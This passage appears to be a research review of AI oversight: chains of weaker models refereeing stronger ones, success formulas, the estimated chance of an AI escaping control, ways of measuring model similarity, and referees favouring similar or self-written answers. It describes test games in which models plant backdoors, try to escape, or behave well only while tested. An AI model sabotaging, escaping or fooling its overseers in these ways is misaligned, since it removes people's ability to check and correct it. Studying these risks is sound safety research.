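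Updating the referee along with the players may make it harder to exploit, but it also removes the fixed standard for measuring the players. If the approval rate drops from 80 to 70 per cent, the player may have got worse or the referee may have become stricter. Saving the original referee makes it possible to tell which happened. Zhou had the original Qwen3-4B judge wrong answers from before and after training, and it approved 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 89 per cent of the later ones. The referee was the same both times, so the increase must have come from the answers.

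One can instead measure a change in the referee by having the old and new versions judge the same saved answers. That test also goes out of date, because a referee retrained on a player's past mistakes may recognise those mistakes and still miss the ones the player learns next.

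## Can a chain of referees span a gap too wide for one?

Besides retraining a referee to keep it close to its players, developers can put more referees between them. A weak referee checks a slightly stronger model, which then referees a stronger one, and so on up to the model to be overseen. Engels and colleagues call this Nested Scalable Oversight, or nested oversight for short. They worked out how likely such a chain is to succeed and how many steps it should have.

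### Earlier versions of the idea

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it, the method builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. A model trained on that signal can then help with the subquestions of a harder question.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year, and this method is closer to a chain of referees. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and successively more capable reward models help train more powerful systems.

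*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested a chain in which each model learned from labels produced by the one before it, with two intermediate sizes between the weakest model and the largest. On chess puzzles, this worked better than training the largest model directly on the weakest model's labels. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The chain had less to improve in those two settings, because a single step had become less effective over wider gaps only in chess.

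### The probability that every step succeeds

Engels and colleagues start with a referee and a target player that is Δ_general points ahead in general Elo, and divide this gap into n equal steps. In the first game, the referee faces a player Δ_general/n points above it. A model at that player's level referees the second game against a player another Δ_general/n points higher, and so on until the last game, which is against the target.

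The model also needs the domain gap, Δ_domain, which is the target's domain Elo as a player minus the starting referee's domain Elo as a referee. The referee's and player's lines have slopes m_G and m_H, as before. If the starting referee's domain Elo is set to zero and the games are numbered from j = 0, the ratings in game j are

G_j = j × m_G × Δ_general / n

H_j = Δ_domain − m_H × Δ_general + (j + 1) × m_H × Δ_general / n

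The formula for H_j starts from the target's rating, moves down the player's line to the starting referee's general level, and then moves back up one step at a time. In the last game, where j = n − 1, H_j equals Δ_domain.

The chain succeeds only if the referee wins every game, so its probability of success is the product

p(n) = p₀ × p₁ × … × pₙ₋₁, where p_j = 1 / (1 + 10^((H_j − G_j)/400))

When both slopes are 1, the gap is the same in every game and the product becomes

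p(n) = (1 + 10^((Δ_domain − Δ_general + Δ_general/n)/400))^(−n)

Suppose the target is 500 general points ahead of the starting referee but only 300 domain points ahead. The rules must then give the referee an advantage of 200 domain points over any player with the same general rating.

| Steps | Player's lead in each game | Referee wins one game | Referee wins every game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
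| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

A chain of two steps is the most likely to succeed. Adding one intermediate referee nearly triples the chance of winning each game, which more than makes up for having to win twice. A third step raises the chance again, but not by enough to make up for having to win a third game. However small the steps are, the chance of winning a single game can't exceed 76 per cent, which is the referee's chance against an equally strong player when the referee has a 200-point head start. A long enough chain will therefore almost always fail at some step.

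### When a chain beats a single game

A chain helps because the referee gets its head start again in every game. In the example, the player leads by 300 points in a single game, but its leads in a two-step chain add up to only 100. For any pair of slopes, the leads in a chain of n steps add up to

Δ_domain − (n − 1) × (m × Δ_general − Δ_domain)

where m is the average of m_G and m_H. If Δ_domain is at least m × Δ_general, this total is no smaller than the lead in a single game, and the chain is certain to do worse.

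If the odds against the referee in game j are q_j, it wins that game with probability 1/(1 + q_j). Its chance of winning every game is 1 divided by the product of all the terms (1 + q_j). Expanded, that product equals 1, plus the product of all the q_j, plus other positive terms. The referee is therefore less likely to win the whole chain than to win a single game whose lead equals the total of all the leads. If that total is at least Δ_domain, the referee should face the target directly.

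Engels and colleagues found the same boundary in their numerical results, with a single step always appearing to be best on one side. When the two slopes were unequal, the boundary followed their average. A game with slopes of 1 and no head start lies exactly on the boundary. If the target is 400 points ahead in such a game, a single referee wins 9.1 per cent of the time, a two-step chain 5.8 per cent and a four-step chain 1.7 per cent.

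A chain helps only if weaker players are easier to referee, which being on the right side of the boundary doesn't guarantee. If the player's line is completely flat, the first opponent is as hard to referee as the target, so further games can only reduce the chance of success.

### The best number of steps

Engels and colleagues couldn't find a general formula for the best number of steps, n*, so they calculated it numerically. They did derive results for some special cases with slopes of 1.

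When the game strongly favours the referee, it rarely loses, and the chance that the chain fails is roughly the number of games times the chance of losing one:

P(failure) ≈ n × 10^((Δ_domain − Δ_general + Δ_general/n)/400)

More steps increase the factor n but reduce the exponent. Setting the derivative to zero gives

n* = Δ_general × ln(10) / 400

Each step then covers about 174 general points, regardless of the total gap. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps, and the best whole number is 9.

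When the game strongly favours the player, a single step is best. The referee will probably lose any given game, so each extra game makes success much less likely. A single step is also best when Δ_domain equals Δ_general, because the game is then on the boundary described above.

Chains are most useful for wide gaps in games that strongly favour the referee. The table shows how many times more likely oversight is to fail than in a single game where the referee and player have the same general rating.

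| General gap | Single game | Best chain | Steps in best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 times | 6.3 times | 2 |
| 800 | 100 times | 12.6 times | 5 |
| 1,500 | 5,623 times | 23.5 times | 9 |

A single referee's failure rate grows exponentially with the gap, while the best chain's grows roughly in proportion to it. If a referee fails once in a million games against a player at its own level, it fails 0.56 per cent of the time against a player 1,500 points higher. A nine-step chain across the same gap would fail 0.0023 per cent of the time.

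The gain is much smaller at 400 points. A single referee needs a head start of 2,400 domain points to fail only once in 100,000 attempts, and a two-step chain still needs 2,320, so a chain can't replace a game that strongly favours the referee.

### Which end of the gap moves

Engels and colleagues report that oversight gets easier when the general gap grows and the domain gap stays the same, a result they call counter-intuitive. In the example with a general gap of 500 points and a domain gap of 300, the best chain succeeds 18.4 per cent of the time. If the general gap is 700 points and the domain gap is still 300, a four-step chain succeeds 38.0 per cent of the time.

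This happens because the target has the same domain Elo as before but needs 200 more general points to reach it. Every player with a lower general rating is therefore weaker at the game, and the referee's head start doubles from 200 to 400 points. This compares two different games, so it doesn't mean that a more capable target is easier to oversee.

In any one game, making the target stronger usually widens both gaps. With slopes of 1, a target 200 general points stronger is also 200 domain points stronger, so the gaps in the example grow from 500 and 300 to 700 and 500. The best chain then has three steps and succeeds only 9.2 per cent of the time.

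For their own games, Engels and colleagues keep the starting referee fixed and make the target stronger. They assume every model lies exactly on the fitted lines. The table shows their estimates for a target 400 general points ahead, using the best number of steps.

| Game | Chance of success | Best number of steps as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Rises |
| Debate | 51.7% | Rises |
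| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Two over a middle range, then one |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Rises |

These estimates are for one starting referee, whose general rating Engels and colleagues don't state. The two slopes are unequal in all four games, so a referee with a different general rating could have a different chance against a target 400 points ahead of it.

The unequal slopes also explain the unusual pattern in Backdoor Code. At low general ratings, the referee has the advantage and an intermediate step can help. But the player's line is steeper, so at high enough ratings the player has the advantage and an intermediate step only adds another game that favours the player.

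Engels and colleagues attribute the levelling off of the Debate estimate at about 50 per cent to guessing. But guessing gives 50 per cent only in a single game. Two guessing referees would both be right 25 per cent of the time, and three would all be right 12.5 per cent of the time. For a chain to stay near 50 per cent, the later referees must be right almost every time, so most of the risk is in the first game. A first referee that is right about half the time provides little reason to trust the model it approves.

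Errors in the fitted lines also build up along a chain. Suppose four referees each appear to have an 80 per cent chance of winning, which gives the chain a 41 per cent chance. The true figure is 32 per cent if the lines overstate every referee's chance by 5 points, and 52 per cent if they understate it by the same amount. The errors won't cancel out, because every step uses the same two lines.

Dividing the gap into equal steps is best when the slopes are equal. When they differ, as they do in all four games, unequal steps could do slightly better, so the published estimates may be a little low.

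### What winning a game establishes

Engels and colleagues ran only single games and never made a defeated player the referee of the next one, so the chain exists only in their calculation. The formula assumes that after each win, a model at the player's level will referee honestly and as well as its rating predicts.

This is a large assumption, because every player in these games is trying to defeat oversight. In Backdoor Code, the referee wins if it finds the fault that the player planted. Finding it shows that the player is a saboteur, so there is little reason to trust that player to inspect other models' programs. A player that fails to escape in Wargames still has instructions to escape. Before either player could become a referee, someone would have to retrain or replace it and confirm that this had worked, and the formula leaves out the chance that this step fails.

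In another respect, the formula may be too pessimistic, because it treats every candidate as an adversary. Suppose 10 out of 100 candidate models are untrustworthy, and the referee catches 6 of them while approving all 90 trustworthy ones. Then 90 of the 94 approved models, or about 96 per cent, are trustworthy, even though the referee catches only 60 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. To calculate this for a real chain, we would need to know what share of candidates are untrustworthy and how often the referee rejects trustworthy ones, and the four games don't measure either.

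Even a perfect referee learns little about a model from one piece of work. If a model sabotages 1 task in 100, it has a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 tasks without sabotaging any of them. The referee would need to check 299 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one act of sabotage, and a model that behaved well only while being tested could pass all of them.

### Dependence between steps

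Multiplying the success rates assumes that winning one game doesn't change the chance of winning the next. Engels and colleagues note that real steps may depend on one another in ways that increase or reduce the errors.

If successes tend to occur together, the chain succeeds more often than the product of the success rates for each game. If four games are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the referees win all four 41 per cent of the time. But suppose that half of all chains involve a form of deception that every referee recognises, while in the other half each referee independently has a 60 per cent chance of recognising it. The average success rate in each game is still 80 per cent, but the referees now win all four games 56 per cent of the time, because more of the failures fall in the same chains.

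However, these failures are harder to correct. Running a failed chain again with similar models may repeat the failure, since their mistakes may have the same cause. If the failures were independent, a second attempt would be more likely to catch what the first one missed.

Dependence is most dangerous when an early referee makes a mistake that nobody notices. If it approves an untrustworthy model, that model referees the next game and may approve another untrustworthy one. The high success rates of later referees no longer apply, because they come from games in which the referee was trying to win. In the four-step example from the first table, the first game has a 39 per cent chance of going wrong. If it does, the other three can't correct the mistake, and the chain may still appear to have passed every check.

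Extra effort therefore helps most in the earliest games. It would also help to test the models at each level on questions with known answers, or to have a referee from outside the chain check them, since neither method relies on the previous referee's verdict.

Training can create dependence too. Burns and colleagues found that their stronger models often agreed with the weaker supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. Larger models copied fewer of them. A chain might therefore lose some errors but pass on the ones that are easiest to learn from model to model.

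### If a line levels off

The estimates for the four games also assume that neither the referee's line nor the player's plateaus. Engels and colleagues argue that plateaus can be ignored when searching for the best strategy, but an unexpected plateau would still change the chance of success.

In the earlier example, with a general gap of 700 points, a domain gap of 500 and slopes of 1, the best chain has three steps and succeeds 9.2 per cent of the time. If the referee's line levels off 300 general points above the starting referee, the last referee is much weaker than expected and the same chain succeeds only 4.9 per cent of the time. A single intermediate referee at the start of the plateau would do better, succeeding 8.6 per cent of the time. Referees with more general capability than that would be no better at the game.

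A plateau in the player's line has the opposite effect. If players stop improving at 200 general points below the target, the original three-step chain succeeds 14.8 per cent of the time. One can't tell which line will level off first without testing stronger models.

### Later experiments with chains

More recent studies have built chains of models for training rather than for refereeing adversarial players. They show whether ability survives several steps, as it must in nested oversight.

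Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions, and the teacher scores each token (a word or part of a word) by how likely the teacher would be to produce it. Only the smallest model learned from correct answers through reinforcement learning. It then taught a larger model, whose best version taught the next one. For comparison, the smallest model also taught each larger model directly.

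| Student | Taught directly by the smallest model | Taught through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 77.7% | 76.8% |

The table shows each student's highest accuracy on held-out problems. Direct teaching did better than chains at every size, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. Three chains that used another version of the method gave the same result. The differences are small, and with about 6,300 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of more than half a point. The results are therefore stronger evidence that chains didn't help than that they did harm.

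The intermediate teachers were also better at mathematics than the original one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.0 per cent after its training, compared with 39.8 per cent for the smallest model, yet it taught the 3-billion-parameter student no better. In another comparison, a 7-billion-parameter student reached 77.5 per cent with a teacher that scored 63.6 per cent, but only 73.8 per cent with a larger, partly trained teacher that scored 66.0 per cent. These results are a problem for any theory of chains that describes each model by a single rating, because a model's score doesn't fully determine how well it teaches.

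Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got the opposite result by discarding unreliable labels. They trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activations, whether each of its answers was right, then trained the student only on the answers with the highest predicted reliability. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 52.6 per cent, but 98 per cent of the answers kept for training were right. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 87.1 per cent after training on these answers, compared with 87.0 per cent using correct labels and 86.0 per cent using the teacher's unfiltered labels.

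When Uzunoğlu and colleagues used each student as the next teacher, the gains accumulated, and the chain did better than direct teaching as the students grew larger. This suggests that a chain of referees may work better if they can abstain when they are likely to be wrong. In the formula for nested oversight, however, every referee has to decide every game.

The filter needs correct answers to learn from, but they can come from a different set of questions. It worked on new questions in the same format but less well when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A chain that moves to new kinds of task might therefore need new labelled examples.

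None of these experiments included a model that was trying to mislead the next one. They also measured accuracy, which can rise while other faults spread. Bao and colleagues warn that distillation can pass on a teacher's biases and unsafe behaviour, and that a chain may amplify them even when accuracy initially improves.

### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues suggest that the same calculation, applied to more realistic games, could estimate the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. They call this probability the Compton constant, after a story they describe as apocryphal, in which the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues put the chance of the first nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. The paper equates the constant with the referee's chance of winning, but the constant must be the chance of losing, since the referee wins when oversight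 succeeds.

They add that the risk grows if people rely on a chain repeatedly. If people use it once a month and each use has a 1 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance that they are still in control falls to 50 per cent after about 69 months.

For a gap of 400 points, the four existing games would put the constant between 48 and 91 per cent. None of these figures estimates the real risk. The experimenters told every player to work against the referee, so the results leave out the chance that a real system wouldn't try. Missing a fault in a short program or losing a role-play is also very different from losing control of an AI system, which might still have to get past other safeguards.

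## How can the similarity of two models be measured?

An accuracy score shows how many questions a model got wrong but not which ones. If a referee and a player each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, they may have missed the same 20 questions or entirely different ones. This overlap matters when the referee judges from its own knowledge, because it is unlikely to notice a mistake it would have made itself.

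The simplest measure of similarity is how often two models are both right or both wrong. But accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. If two models with 90 per cent accuracy make their errors independently, both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent. Two independent models with 50 per cent accuracy agree on only 50 per cent. Agreement of 82 per cent is therefore no evidence of similarity between models with 90 per cent accuracy, but strong evidence of it between models with 50 per cent accuracy.

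### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this when they compared image-recognition networks with people. If the two accuracies are a₁ and a₂, independent errors would produce an agreement of

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency compares this with the observed agreement, c_obs:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The denominator is the largest possible agreement above chance, and k is the share of it that the two models reach. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, applied to right and wrong answers.

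In three experiments with altered images, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. In two of the three, the consistency between networks' and people's errors was close to zero. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks and people probably recognise objects in different ways. They don't claim that consistent errors would show that two systems work the same way, since different methods can produce the same output, as two sorting algorithms do.

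Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) offer a more intuitive interpretation of k in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two models are equally accurate, k is the share of its results that one model would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the observed agreement.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes two faults in error consistency when it is applied to language models. One is that it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. If two models fail on the same half of the questions but never choose the same wrong option, k is still 1.

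Error consistency also ignores confidence. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49 and 51 per cent and another gives them 51 and 49, their predictions are almost identical, but error consistency counts them as disagreeing because their top answers differ. It counts two models as agreeing fully if they choose the same answer, even when one gives that answer a probability of 99 per cent and the other 51 per cent.

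### Building CAPA

Goel and colleagues' alternative is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It keeps the formula for k but changes both of its ingredients.

On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to each option. If two models each drew an answer at random from their own probabilities, both would draw option i with probability p₁(i) × p₂(i). Adding these products over the options gives the chance that they draw the same answer. The observed agreement is the average over all N questions:

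c_obs = (1/N) × Σ p₁(i) p₂(i), summed over every option of every question

Suppose one model gives four options probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, and another gives them 40, 40, 10 and 10. Multiplying the two probabilities for each option gives 0.28, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. These add up to 0.34, the probability that the models agree on this question. The calculation so far does not require an answer key.

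The chance agreement does need one. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the right option. Independent models would both be right with probability m₁m₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂). If wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, two wrong answers to a question with n options match 1 time in n − 1. This gives

c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × (average of 1/(n − 1))

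Cohen's kappa normally estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category. That makes little sense for multiple-choice questions, because option B on one question is unrelated to option B on the next.

The last step is the same as before:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with their accuracies would. Positive scores mean they agree more often, and negative scores less often. A score near 1 requires both models to put almost all their probability on the same option every time.

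The other extreme, −1, requires that the models never agree and that chance agreement is 0.5. This happens, for example, when two models always choose opposite answers to two-option questions and are each right half the time. On four-option questions, the lowest possible score is −0.5. Goel and colleagues suggest rescaling negative scores for uses where strong disagreement is likely, but models trained to be accurate rarely disagree that much.

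### A worked example

For example, two models might each answer 100 four-option questions with 80 per cent accuracy, putting all their probability on one option per question. Both are right on 70 questions, both are wrong on 10, and only one is right on the remaining 20.

The observed agreement for error consistency is 0.80 and the chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so k = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375.

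For CAPA, suppose the models chose the same wrong option on 5 of the 10 questions they both got wrong. The observed agreement is then (70 + 5)/100 = 0.75, and the chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

| Shared wrong answers, out of 10 | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.42 |

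When the models share no wrong answers, CAPA is still above zero because they are right on the same questions more often than expected by chance. When they share ten, CAPA exceeds error consistency because independent models would rarely choose the same wrong option, which lowers the expected agreement.

Goel and colleagues use a smaller example to show the effect of confidence. Two models answer two questions with two options each. One model gives option A probabilities of 90 and 80 per cent, and the other gives it 70 and 60 per cent. Option A is right only on the first question. Both models choose A both times, so error consistency is 1, but CAPA is only 0.21.

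That may be too low, because the same formula would give the first model a score of only 0.49 against an exact copy of itself. Two models that spread their probability over several answers often draw different ones, even when their probabilities are identical. A low CAPA can therefore result from this spread as well as from a difference between the models. Giving each model's top answer a probability of 1 removes this effect, and Goel and colleagues recommend this when the probabilities are unavailable. It also seems the better choice for a referee that always gives its most probable answer.

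### Small samples and unequal accuracy

Both measures are noisy. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 trials, a 95 per cent interval for error consistency is about 0.2 wide, and they say their points also apply to CAPA. They recommend bootstrapping over the questions to find the interval for a given pair. In the worked example, a standard approximation puts the interval for a CAPA of 0.28 at about 0.10 to 0.46. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,300 questions.

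When two models differ in accuracy, the difference limits how high their CAPA can be, whatever the sample size. Suppose a player is right on 90 per cent of four-option questions and its referee on 60 per cent. Even if the player fails only where the referee fails, and always with the same wrong answer, their CAPA can't exceed 0.33. A wide capability gap therefore makes two models look less similar, so a comparison of several referees with one player should account for each referee's accuracy.

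Klein and colleagues suggest measuring error consistency on questions that the reference participant gets right half the time. The score then equals the share of copied results, regardless of the other participant's accuracy, but a large difference in accuracy still limits how high that share can be.

### What counts as chance?

CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, but many questions include one that reflects a common misconception. Suppose 80 per cent of wrong answers go to one option and 10 per cent to each of the other two. When two independent models are both wrong, they match 66 per cent of the time instead of 33. This alone would give two models a CAPA of 0.04 if each has 80 per cent accuracy, and 0.16 if each has 40 per cent accuracy.

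Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure with the same weakness. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 60 per cent across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. It was 42 per cent across 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13 per cent. Tempting options could explain part of this excess, but they could hardly explain the most extreme case, in which Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

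*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead estimates how tempting each option is from other models' answers. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to work out how often two wrong answers to a given question would match. It leaves out questions that both models get right, because a second model is supposed to help when the first one fails. In the worked example, at least one model is wrong on 30 questions and both give the same wrong answer on 5, so the uncorrected rate of shared wrong answers is 17 per cent.

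A more serious objection is that differences in question difficulty can make two models look similar. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right and each independently gets 60 per cent of the hard half right. Both are 80 per cent accurate overall. Their error consistency is 0.25 and their CAPA on four-option questions is 0.15, although their errors share only the fact that they occur on hard questions.

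In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters on two sets of results, covering 72 and 451 models. Their baseline resembles the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it gives every answer option its own difficulty. After accounting for this baseline, the correlations between the models' errors were much weaker than with the baselines of Goel and Kim, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

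This doesn't prove that the models were independent, because the difficulties came from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues fitted the baseline to OpenAI's models alone, almost no correlation remained, because a question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The correlation returned when they added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so the data alone can't determine which baseline is right. They recommend choosing several defensible baselines in advance and reporting whether the conclusion holds under all of them.

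How much a similarity score needs to account for question difficulty depends on what the score is for. To claim that two models inherited the same flaw from their training, one has to rule out difficulty as the cause of their shared errors. Difficulty matters less when comparing two equally accurate referees for the same player on the same questions, since it should inflate both scores by similar amounts. And a referee that would have given the same wrong answer as the player is likely to approve that answer, whether the cause is a hard question or shared training data.

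A single score also combines different kinds of error. Two referees might wrongly reject the same good answers but wrongly approve different bad ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the same agreement score can correspond to very different error correlations. It therefore uses measures such as CAPA only as a first screen and estimates the correlation separately for good and bad items, which requires labelled decisions.

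### Answers without options

Referees mostly judge free text, which has no list of options whose probabilities can be compared. For short answers, Goel and colleagues suggest counting how often the two models give exactly the same answer. This works for a name or a number but not for an essay. Independent wrong answers would almost never match, so the agreement expected by chance is just a₁a₂. If the 100 questions in the worked example had been open-ended, with the same results, the score would be (0.75 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.31.

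When answers are numbers, one can correlate the sizes of two models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did this for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The average correlation over 105 pairs of models was 0.83, but a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated it. Methods less sensitive to these questions gave 0.64 to 0.67.

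*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models that forecast 568 events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Such figures need a baseline too. Two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, because their forecasts miss each outcome by the same amount.

For longer texts, a common method is to convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. Tieman and Markou compared this with a measure based on file compression. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

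NCD = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 700 bytes together, the distance is 0.6. If they share more patterns and compress to 550, it is 0.3. Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes of every response and measured the distances again, which let them remove the part of the distance that came from how often each character appeared rather than from their order.

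They applied both measures to about 190,000 responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked which one predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. With the models' accuracy held constant, distance in meaning barely predicted shared errors. Models further apart on the compression measure shared fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.15, or −0.22 when distance in meaning was also held constant. The latter correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its uncertainty interval included zero on six.

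A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in rank, so the measure reveals little about a particular referee and player. The measure might help in choosing candidates from a large pool when there is no answer key. Without the shuffling step, the correlation changed sign, and more distant models shared slightly more errors.

None of these methods detects whether two essays make the same mistake in different words. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), which used CAPA to compare a model's answers in different languages, notes the lack of free-text measures that account for shared errors. Jo and colleagues add that nobody has settled on a suitable chance baseline for free text. A third model could read both essays and decide whether their mistakes match, but it would be acting as a referee, and its similarity to the models that wrote them could affect the result.

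## Does a referee favour players that resemble it?

A referee resembles a player most closely when the two are the same model. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without being told who had written which. The researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the order often changed a model's choice (89 per cent of the time for Llama 2).

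Such a test can detect self-preference without human judgements of quality. Suppose GPT-4 chooses its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70 per cent of the time. If GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, it would choose its own 30 per cent of the time, and the two figures would add up to 100. For every pair of models tested, they added up to more than 100. At least one model in each pair must therefore have favoured itself, though we can't tell which from the sum.

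The models could also recognise their own work to some extent. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell roughly in step. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary the prompt labelled as theirs, even when the label was false.

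Several leaderboards try to avoid a referee's bias towards its own writing by leaving the referee out of the ranking. This is enough only if the referee doesn't also favour writing by models that resemble it.

### Nine referees and 39 players

Goel and colleagues tested whether referees also favour other models that resemble them. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 subjects, choosing ones that still make sense without answer options. Every player answered each question twice, once by picking an option and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each player's accuracy and its similarity to each referee, measured by CAPA. The referees then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. A player's score from a referee is the share of its free-text answers that the referee marked right.

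All nine referees gave higher scores to players that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this must reflect ability, because more accurate players deserve higher scores and also tend to be more similar to a capable referee. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly similarity and score are related after adjusting for the players' accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for three smaller referees, so similarity accounts for about 12 to 42 per cent of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained.

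In one case, the preference reversed a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, a term from research on recruiters who prefer candidates with knowledge and skills like their own. Shared mistakes could produce it even if style and authorship played no part. Suppose a referee approves an answer only when it would have given the same one, so a player's score is how often the two agree. Suppose also that the referee is right on 60 per cent of four-option questions and two players are each right on 50 per cent. If one player has a CAPA of 0.1 with the referee and the other 0.3, the first scores 43 per cent and the second 56 per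 cent.

### Bias or quality?

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity is the cause. That would require making a model less similar to its referee without making it less capable, which they call a challenging open problem.

Multiple-choice accuracy is also an imperfect control. A player can reach the right option by eliminating the others, so its accuracy may be different when it answers in free text. If the small Qwen model loses less accuracy than Llama without the options, its higher score may be partly deserved. More generally, an imperfect measure of ability leaves some of the effect of ability in the partial correlation. Grading the free-text answers against the key would be a more direct control.

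The same difficulty affects self-preference, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates legitimate self-preference, where the model's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where the model prefers its own answer even though it is worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference was most common on questions the referee had got wrong. Stronger models got fewer questions wrong but showed more harmful bias when they did.

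Even that result may exaggerate the role of authorship. A referee that couldn't solve a question may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it will often choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the referee's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then only how much more likely the referee is to choose its own wrong answer than the substitute.

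| Referee | Task | Probability of preferring its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | General knowledge | 43.2% | +0.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Some of these rows involve few questions (20 for Qwen2.5-72B), but the study covers 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On news summaries like those in the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's, although GPT-5 judged which summary was inferior. Self-preference remained after the control mainly in larger models, such as the bigger Qwen2.5 models.

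*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. Before controls, the ten referees ranged from Kimi K2.6, which rated its own work 1.09 points above that of others, to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which rated its own 0.90 points below. The apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

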